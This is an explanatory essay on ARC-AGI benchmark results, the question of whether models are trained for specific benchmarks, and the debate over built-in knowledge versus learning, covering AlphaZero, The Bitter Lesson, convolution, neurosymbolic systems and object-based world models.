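*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, concludes that high scores require learning how to learn and representing a task by its parts. It bases this on the success of systems that combine program writing with adaptation during the test. Their success shows that this combination works, but it doesn't rule out other methods. The survey also finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of efficiency.

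### What the laboratories have not disclosed

Much less is known about how the commercial models were trained. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and alignment. The reinforcement learning could have included thousands of made-up games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, but the description is too general to tell whether it did.

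When ARC Prize tested an early version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, OpenAI told it that the model had trained on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles. This was allowed, since ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, but it means that at least the format was not new to the model.

ARC Prize keeps the scored puzzles and games private, which makes it much harder for developers to train on the answers, but they can still train on other games of the same kind. A hidden game with new rules might then be no more out-of-distribution than a new photograph of a robin is for the bird recogniser.

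This also makes it impossible to calculate Astra's score on Chollet's measure. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. That is strong evidence of efficiency within a game. But Chollet's formula also divides by the experience and knowledge a player brings to the game, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much relevant practice Astra had. The human players had decades of life experience and had perhaps played many video games, which is just as hard to measure.

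### General learning or practice for the test?

One explanation for the scores is that general training has given the models the core knowledge they lacked. If so, a model that does well on one benchmark should do fairly well on another that needs the same knowledge in a new format, even on the day it is released. The other explanation is that developers trained their models for each benchmark. In that case, scores on a new format should start near zero and rise once developers have had time to train for it.

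ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both began with scores near zero, as the second explanation predicts. Several models that are good at the older puzzles also still do badly at the games:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

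However, the games also require exploration and a long memory, which the older puzzles do not. A model could understand objects and still fail because it forgot what it had tried. GPT-5.6 Sol improved without any change to its weights, which shows that this was part of the problem. Models such as Inkling 2 Small may also lack general training on long tasks, rather than practice on games like these.

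Results outside ARC could help separate the explanations, but so far they support different ones. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) includes an early version of a new test of whether language models can understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, high enough that Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks. These scores are consistent with general learning, but they would be easier to interpret alongside results from people and older models.

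TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but that users complain it interrupts long tasks with strange questions and repeats steps in a loop. The model also did no better than GPT-6 Astra on an index of programming tasks. The commentator thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a general ability to infer goals, a model with a perfect score should be better at this. However, complaints are weak evidence, because satisfied users have less reason to write.

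Both explanations could be partly right. Lake and Baroni's network learned to recombine words by practising on many small problems, and practice on many games could likewise teach a model to explore unfamiliar ones. Even if developers did train for these tasks, the model learned from data, so the scores count against the strong nativist claim for tasks of this kind. The weak claim, that a learner without innate knowledge needs far more data, remains untested because the amount of practice is unknown.

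A better test would use a new format that needs only core knowledge, with no public examples before the first results. ARC Prize would test models finished before the format was announced and allow the same general memory settings for each. If Astra solved most of the tasks on its first attempt, practice on that format could not be the reason. If it scored near zero and its successor scored 90 per cent six months later, that would suggest the successor had been trained for the benchmark.

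ARC Prize describes Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is a general intelligence. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that always produce the same result from the same action, unlike most real-world situations. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry, that the whole ARC-AGI series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

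ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Such tests may be more useful for tracking what AI can do, but they would be worse at separating the two explanations. A model could fail them because it lacked specialised knowledge of science or engineering, which Chollet designed the original puzzles not to require.

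## Is it better to build knowledge in or to learn it from more data?

Designers of learning systems have to decide how much knowledge to build in, whatever the ARC scores mean. One of the best-known arguments about this concerns programs that play board games.

### What AlphaZero knew before its first game

In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, and AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Neither used records of human games. DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero started as a blank slate, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) described such systems as starting with no knowledge of a game.

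Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, went through the design and found a good deal that the programmers had supplied.

| Built-in part | What it gave the program |
| --- | --- |
| The board and the rules | It never had to discover which moves are legal |
| Tree search | A way to look ahead through moves and replies |
| Convolution | The same response to a pattern of stones anywhere on the board |
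| Rotations and reflections (Go only) | Eight equivalent versions of every position |

Tree search matters because the possibilities multiply so fast. If each player has 20 sensible moves per turn, there are 8,000 ways to play the next three moves. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries promising lines, records how they turn out and uses those results to decide what to try next. The rotations help in Go because a rotated position is just as good for either player. They would do harm in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, so DeepMind left them out. Marcus points out that people who knew both games presumably made this decision, not the learning algorithm.

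Marcus also compares these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no rules or tree search and received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He infers that the board-game programs owed part of their strength to the extra structure. This is plausible but does not rest on an experiment, since he only suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and failed.

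DeepMind's MuZero, a program from 2020, did not need one of the items in the table, AlphaZero's built-in simulation of the rules. It learned its own simulation of how a game responds to moves, and used it for both Go and video games (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*). It still planned by searching ahead. Marcus had expected a system for both kinds of game to need more built-in machinery than either of the earlier systems.

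Marcus considers it indisputable that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, but he is less sure that more innate structure would help AI in general, because nobody had systematically searched for the kinds that help across many problems. His list of ten candidates includes representations of objects, operations over variables, causality and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. When he presented it in a 2017 debate, his opponent Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that none of the ten needed to be innate.

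### Why general methods tend to overtake expert knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from some of the same games. Many researchers in computer chess tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

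Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks the pattern arises because researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount of computing power, even though it keeps getting cheaper. Suppose one program uses expert rules, scores 60 and gains 2 points whenever its computing power doubles. Another relies on search, scores 40 and gains 6 points per doubling. After five doublings both score 70, and the second then pulls ahead. If power doubles every two years, this takes ten years. Most research projects end sooner, so the people who built in the rules would have seen them help.

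Sutton argues that designers should stop building in ideas about such things as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. These examples are close to Spelke's list of core knowledge. Sutton would build in only general methods for discovering such things, above all search and learning.

His own examples support a less strict rule. He says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, and convolution builds in an assumption about a symmetry of space. Buckner suggests a milder reading of the lesson, in which structure is worth building in if it lets a system use more computation to perform better. Tree search meets this condition because a faster computer can search further, whereas a list of good chess openings does not.

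Board games also suit general methods unusually well. A program can play itself a million times, and the rules determine who won each game. Computation alone can't produce a million new records of real cyclones. It can produce simulated ones, but only if someone has built physics into the simulator.

### How one filter covers a whole picture

Convolution shows how the same assumption can help and harm. Take a row of seven pixels, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark, and a filter with the weights −1, 2 and −1. The network places the filter over the first three pixels, multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation:

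yᵢ = −xᵢ₋₁ + 2xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁

| Pixels | Filter outputs | With negatives set to zero | Largest output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 2, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0, 0, 0, −1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2 |

The filter responds to a bright dot between dark neighbours, wherever the dot is. Suppose every dot in training is on the left. Training adjusts the filter's three weights, and the network uses the same three on the right, so it recognises a dot there the first time one appears. An ordinary layer with seven inputs and five outputs has 35 separate weights, and those leading from the right-hand pixels would stay untrained, like the weights for the last digit in Marcus's copying network.

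The last column of the table shows one kind of harm. Many convolutional networks keep only the largest output from each area of the picture. If this network keeps only the largest output from the whole row, it passes on 2 in both cases, and later layers cannot distinguish a dot on the left from one on the right. Discarding position in this way is useful for naming a bird, but it prevents the network from locating the bird on one side of the picture or the other.

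Convolution by itself keeps the position, since the 2 moves with the dot. But it treats a pattern the same way everywhere, which is a poor starting point when the pattern's meaning depends on its position. In Go, a lone stone in the middle of the board has four neighbouring points and a stone in the corner has only two, so the corner stone is easier to capture. Marcus notes this exception for the edges of the board. Weather maps have a similar exception, because cyclones turn anticlockwise in the northern hemisphere and clockwise in the southern. A designer can help by adding an input that marks the edge of the board or the latitude, but that builds in a little more knowledge.

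How much the assumption helps also depends on the amount of data. Convolutional networks beat vision transformers on the chicks' recordings, but transformers trained on far larger datasets got the best scores on the anagram test. Sutton could cite this as another case of a general method catching up with one that has knowledge built in.

### Faculties without innate concepts

LeCun wants to build in little knowledge, but he doesn't expect scale alone to be enough. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun put their hopes in a *world model*, which a system learns by observing and uses to predict what will happen next. They think people get most of their common sense this way. In their view, manipulating symbols, as in algebra, is a skill that humans invented for communication and that each person learns.

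Browning and LeCun illustrate their disagreement with Marcus using DALL-E, an early image generator. When someone requested a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle. By their account, Marcus takes such mistakes as evidence that the system doesn't understand how the parts of a sentence fit together, and that it never will without built-in symbols. Browning and LeCun think that reasoning with symbols comes in degrees and that training can improve it. Lake and Baroni later trained a standard network to recombine words, which fits this position, though the network practised on specially chosen problems and did not learn by observing the world.

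Buckner defends a position between Marcus and the most radical empiricists. He argues that when John Locke compared the newborn mind to blank paper, Locke meant only that it had no ideas. Locke still assumed innate faculties such as memory and reflection. Buckner's own version of this view, which he calls the Transformation Principle, is that the mind's simple concepts first arise when general-purpose operations transform what the senses deliver. The principle allows the operations to be innate, but not the concepts.

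Buckner distinguishes general-purpose from specialised machinery by the range of inputs that activates it. A mechanism that responds only to flies and controls only the darting of a tongue is highly specialised, while a memory that can store any experience is general. He therefore accepts AlphaZero's tree search if it works equally well for many other problems, but is more suspicious of tuning the convolutional layers to Go. He also accepts convolution itself, because it can be used on data that have nothing to do with space. For example, a filter that slides along a sound recording can detect the same syllable whether it comes early or late.

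This answers Marcus's charge that empiricists who use convolution contradict themselves. But the line Buckner draws is blurry for the concept of an object, which is the case that matters most here. That concept applies to cups, birds, cars and planets, so by his own measure it is fairly general too. He acknowledges that the gap between moderate nativists and moderate empiricists has become small, and suggests settling the remaining disagreement by experiment, comparing systems that start with abstract knowledge to systems that have only general capacities to learn it.

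### A model that started with objects

An early experiment of this kind was PLATO, a model that Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022. It learned from simulated videos and received an outline of every object in each frame. One part of the model turned each object into a list of numbers. Another part predicted each object's next list from the earlier lists of all the objects, so it could learn how objects affect each other. The researchers then measured how far its predictions were from what happened in videos of possible and impossible events, as others later did with V-JEPA.

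Piloto and colleagues compared PLATO with models that learned from the same videos but represented each frame as a whole. PLATO was much better at distinguishing possible from impossible events. This is evidence that dividing a scene into objects helps a network learn physics. However, PLATO did not have to find the objects, which is much of the difficulty in a real scene. It still had to learn how objects behave, so the researchers had built in the idea of separate objects but not the full set of expectations that Spelke attributes to infants.

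Later models made built-in objects look less necessary. V-JEPA learned to detect many impossible events without them, and Aw and colleagues' network found objects without being given their outlines, though it relied partly on a rule its makers supplied. V-JEPA remained weak on solidity, which depends on how two objects interact, and a model that represents objects separately, as PLATO does, might have an advantage there. These studies don't show whether it does, because PLATO and V-JEPA differ in data, size and tests.

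### Rules joined to networks

*Neurosymbolic* systems combine neural networks with explicit rules, as Marcus recommends. A simple one adds two handwritten digits. For each picture, a network gives a probability to every digit, and the rule of addition combines them:

p(sum is s) = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(s − a)

The sum runs over every digit a that the first picture might show. If the network assigns nearly all its probability to 4 for the second digit but splits it between 3 and 8 for the first, a correct answer of 7 implies that the first digit is 3. The network can learn to read digits this way without a label for any single digit.

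Browning and LeCun object that a module of discrete symbols does not fit with deep learning, because a strict rule has no slopes for gradient descent to follow. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) calls this a misconception. Only the network has to learn by gradient descent. In the formula above, a small change in p₁ slightly changes the probability of the right sum, even though the rule of addition is fixed.

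Marra and colleagues, who wrote their paper after a workshop in 2026, cite studies in which systems of this kind generalised better than networks alone, from short additions to longer ones and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Another system they cite generalised from small sorting problems to larger ones. In all these tasks, people know the rules exactly, and the rules stay the same as the problem grows. Marra and colleagues also suggest that explicit rules would allow smaller models and less training data, but they call this a research hypothesis.

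A system can also satisfy its rules without learning what its makers intended. Suppose a network sees three pictures of digits and is told only that the first two must add up to the third. It can label every picture 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. Exact reasoning can also be very slow, since even thirty yes/no facts have 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations. Faster approximations exist, but they give up some of the certainty that made rules attractive.

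In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger theoretical claim that a model generalises beyond its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that produced the data, and that a close approximation is not enough. In one small test, they trained a ReLU network with twelve hidden units to trace a circle. It drew a twelve-cornered polygon whose distance from the centre was wrong by up to 0.08. In another, they fitted the curve y = x² with a network of fixed size. Increasing the training points from 5 to 150 cut the largest error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly by putting the corners in better places, but the network still drew straight lines between them.

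These tests confirm that an approximation has errors even inside its training range. They do not show that only exact models generalise, unless "generalise" means getting the answer exactly right. Wan's videos of lamps outside the range of its training clips were not exact, but they were close enough to be a useful generalisation.

Rocha and colleagues point out that when a system combines learned and exact parts, its answer inherits the limits of every learned part that helped to produce it. If a network reads each handwritten digit correctly 99 per cent of the time, it reads all the digits of two ten-digit numbers correctly with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Even a perfect rule of addition cannot correct misread digits. They also say that existing methods are exact only where a person supplied the right structure. They want future systems to find exact rules by themselves, an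 aim Sutton would share.

Large language models may already be a more successful hybrid than the kind Marcus had in mind. Marra and colleagues note that these models use theorem provers and other symbolic tools, both to solve problems and to produce training data. In the Flip Test, Gemini 4 Argon did better when it wrote programs to measure the picture. In such cases, the model has learned when to use a tool that contains the exact rules.

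### Teaching core knowledge with simulated experiments

Designers can also put knowledge into the training data. Luo, Li and Deng, who also worked on the test of core knowledge in 230 models, propose doing this with experiments from child psychology (*The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, 2025). In one of Piaget's experiments, a child looks at three model mountains and chooses the photograph that shows what a doll sees from another side. Simulation software could generate huge numbers of versions of this task, with different mountains and viewpoints, and work out the right answer to each.

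Their case rests on three possible explanations for why models lack core knowledge. Models may need innate faculties. They may have the knowledge, but spread so widely among their weights that they can't use it reliably. Or learning simple and advanced things at the same time may have hindered them, whereas children learn the simple things first. The researchers argue that none of these explanations proves that current designs can't learn core knowledge. This is a reasonable argument for trying the experiment, but the paper does not report one.

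Related results are mildly encouraging, since training on simulated falls helped video generators predict real ones. The main risk is that a model would learn the task without learning the concept it tests. The test of 230 models already includes a version of the three mountains task, so a model trained on a million examples of that task might do very well and still fail to judge whether a driver can see a cyclist behind a van. A fair test would train the model on the mountains task and evaluate it on different situations, such as the one with the van.

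If the model passed, it would be hard to say whether its knowledge was learned or built in. It would have learned from examples, but people would have chosen the concepts and written the laws of motion into the simulator. This would weaken the strong nativist claim, since the knowledge would not be innate, but Marcus could still argue that somebody had to decide what the system needed to know.

### Learners that choose their own examples

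Dupoux and his co-authors, including LeCun, think the trouble with current models is instead that engineers collect the data, decide the order of training and usually end training before anyone uses the model. A child, by contrast, can push a box to find out whether it will fall. Dupoux and his colleagues therefore propose a learner with three parts. System A learns by watching, System B learns by acting, and System M selects which of them to use. For instance, if System A keeps making bad predictions about a toy, System M might have System B pick it up, which gives System A new data.

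The paper contains no experiments with this design. Its evidence comes from animals, children, and programs that have some parts of the design. MuZero combines a learned simulation with planning. Another program learned to describe Atari screens from the pixels alone, and then played as well as one that received hand-coded descriptions. Both programs play games, where few actions are possible and mistakes do no harm.

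Nobody yet knows how to set up all three parts so that learning can begin. The researchers suggest simulated evolution, in which a program tries many starting designs and keeps those that learn best. But the program has to simulate a whole life to score each design. At an hour per life, one computer would need about 114 years to simulate a million lives. The researchers think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

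The proposal also allows for more innate structure than one might expect from LeCun's side of the 2017 debate. The researchers say that no animal starts with a randomly connected brain, and System M's rules for when to explore, plan or act would be fixed from the start. System M could also respond to built-in signals, such as faces. The researchers note that an infant's preference for faces is little more than a liking for a dark T-shape on a white background. None of this is a concept of an object, so Buckner could accept most of it. A nativist could reply that evolution still had to determine what the infant learns about first.

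### Exact laws and rules of thumb

These disagreements partly reflect the problems each side has in mind. Suppose a general learner has an error of 100/n after n training examples. A learner with a correct assumption built in needs a tenth of the data, so its error is 10/n. If the assumption is slightly wrong, the learner improves just as quickly at first, but its error never falls below 5.

| Examples | No assumption | Correct assumption | Slightly wrong assumption |
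| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| 18 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

The last column follows Sutton's pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps while data are scarce, then stops helping and finally holds the system back. A correct assumption never holds the system back, although its advantage may become too small to matter. The table covers only test cases like those in training. Outside that range, more data of the same kind may not reduce the general learner's error, so a correct law helps more there and a wrong one can do more harm.

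Arithmetic and board games have exact rules that are easy to build in, but nobody knows such rules for recognising cats or understanding a conversation. Browning and LeCun recall that early AI researchers spent years trying to write down expert knowledge as rules and found the world too ambiguous for this. Weather lies in between because forecasters know the equations of motion but have to approximate the clouds, which may be one reason combining physics with learning has worked well there.

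Core knowledge is more a rule of thumb than a law. Cups and birds move as wholes, but water, smoke and shadows do not. A system that trains on millions of hours of video could learn both the rule and its exceptions, and a strict built-in rule might make the exceptions harder to learn. A newborn animal doesn't have that much data. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which could die if it had to learn about falling by trial and error. Natural selection may therefore have favoured built-in expectations that an engineer with plenty of data could leave out.

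When mistakes are dangerous, it makes sense to build in a rule even if a network could learn it from enough accidents. Marra and colleagues describe *shielding*, in which explicit rules block unsafe actions both in training and in use. But the rules still depend on what the network perceives. In one of their examples, a driving system learns to treat pedestrians as red lights, which is harmless while it has to stop for both. If the same network is used in an ambulance that may cross red lights, the ambulance will drive on when someone steps into the road.
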